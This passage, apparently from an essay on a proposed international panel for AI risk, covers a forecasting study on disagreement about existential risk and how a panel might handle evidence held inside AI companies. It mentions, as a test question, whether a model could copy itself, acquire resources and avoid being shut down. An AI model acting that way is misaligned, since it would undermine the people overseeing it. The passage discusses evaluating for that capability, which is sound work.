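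The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 22 people. Half were worried about AI and gave a median probability of 20% that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other half were sceptical, most of them forecasters with excellent records on other subjects, and gave a median of 0.12%. For about two months, the two groups read and discussed each other's arguments.

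Neither group moved far towards the other. The organisers asked them to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups by roughly one point.

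One point is small, but it is an average over both possible answers, and an answer that someone thought unlikely would move that person further. The result still suggests that better testing alone will not end the argument over AI risk, since most of the disagreement concerns what happens after 2030 and how much proof an extraordinary claim needs. The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a collapse in population or in well-being, in the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the worried group gave it 40%.

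Adversarial collaboration is more promising for narrow questions, such as whether a particular model can take over a computer network. A sceptic and a pessimist who agree on a test's thresholds in advance are already doing a small version of it. Adversarial collaboration also does more for a panel than balancing its membership, because opponents who have to write one document together find out which parts of their dispute are about facts.

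### When the evidence is inside companies

The IPCC can ask readers to trust its summary because they can look up the studies it draws on. Its procedures let authors use unpublished material only if reviewers can see it and the authors can justify including it. An AI panel with the same rule would have to leave out the redacted evidence behind METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, even though that evidence bears on one of the most important questions the panel would face.

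The panel could relax the rule and let a few members read confidential files. Its conclusions would then rest on evidence that outsiders can't check, a problem the IPCC's public comments and replies were meant to solve. The panel would also have no power to make a company hand anything over, and it couldn't tell whether it had received everything. The European Commission has such powers over models on the European market, but neither AI panel does.

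Even a panel that keeps to public evidence could label each important claim by who has been able to check it: anyone, an evaluator with access, or only the developer. Claims that only the developer has been able to check would rarely deserve more than low confidence on the IPCC's scale, however sure the company was. The panel could also publish a short list of the numbers it had asked companies for and whether they answered. Developers that promote their openness would not want to be listed as refusing, and they would find a panel with members from 37 countries harder to dismiss than a critical blog.

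The panel could also pool results from different evaluators, as medical reviewers pool trials, but only if the evaluators used common measures and reported their failures. The register of incidents in the October letter would help most, because it would record what models did outside the developer's own systems. Victims there, such as Hugging Face, have their own evidence, so the panel would not have to rely on the developer's account.
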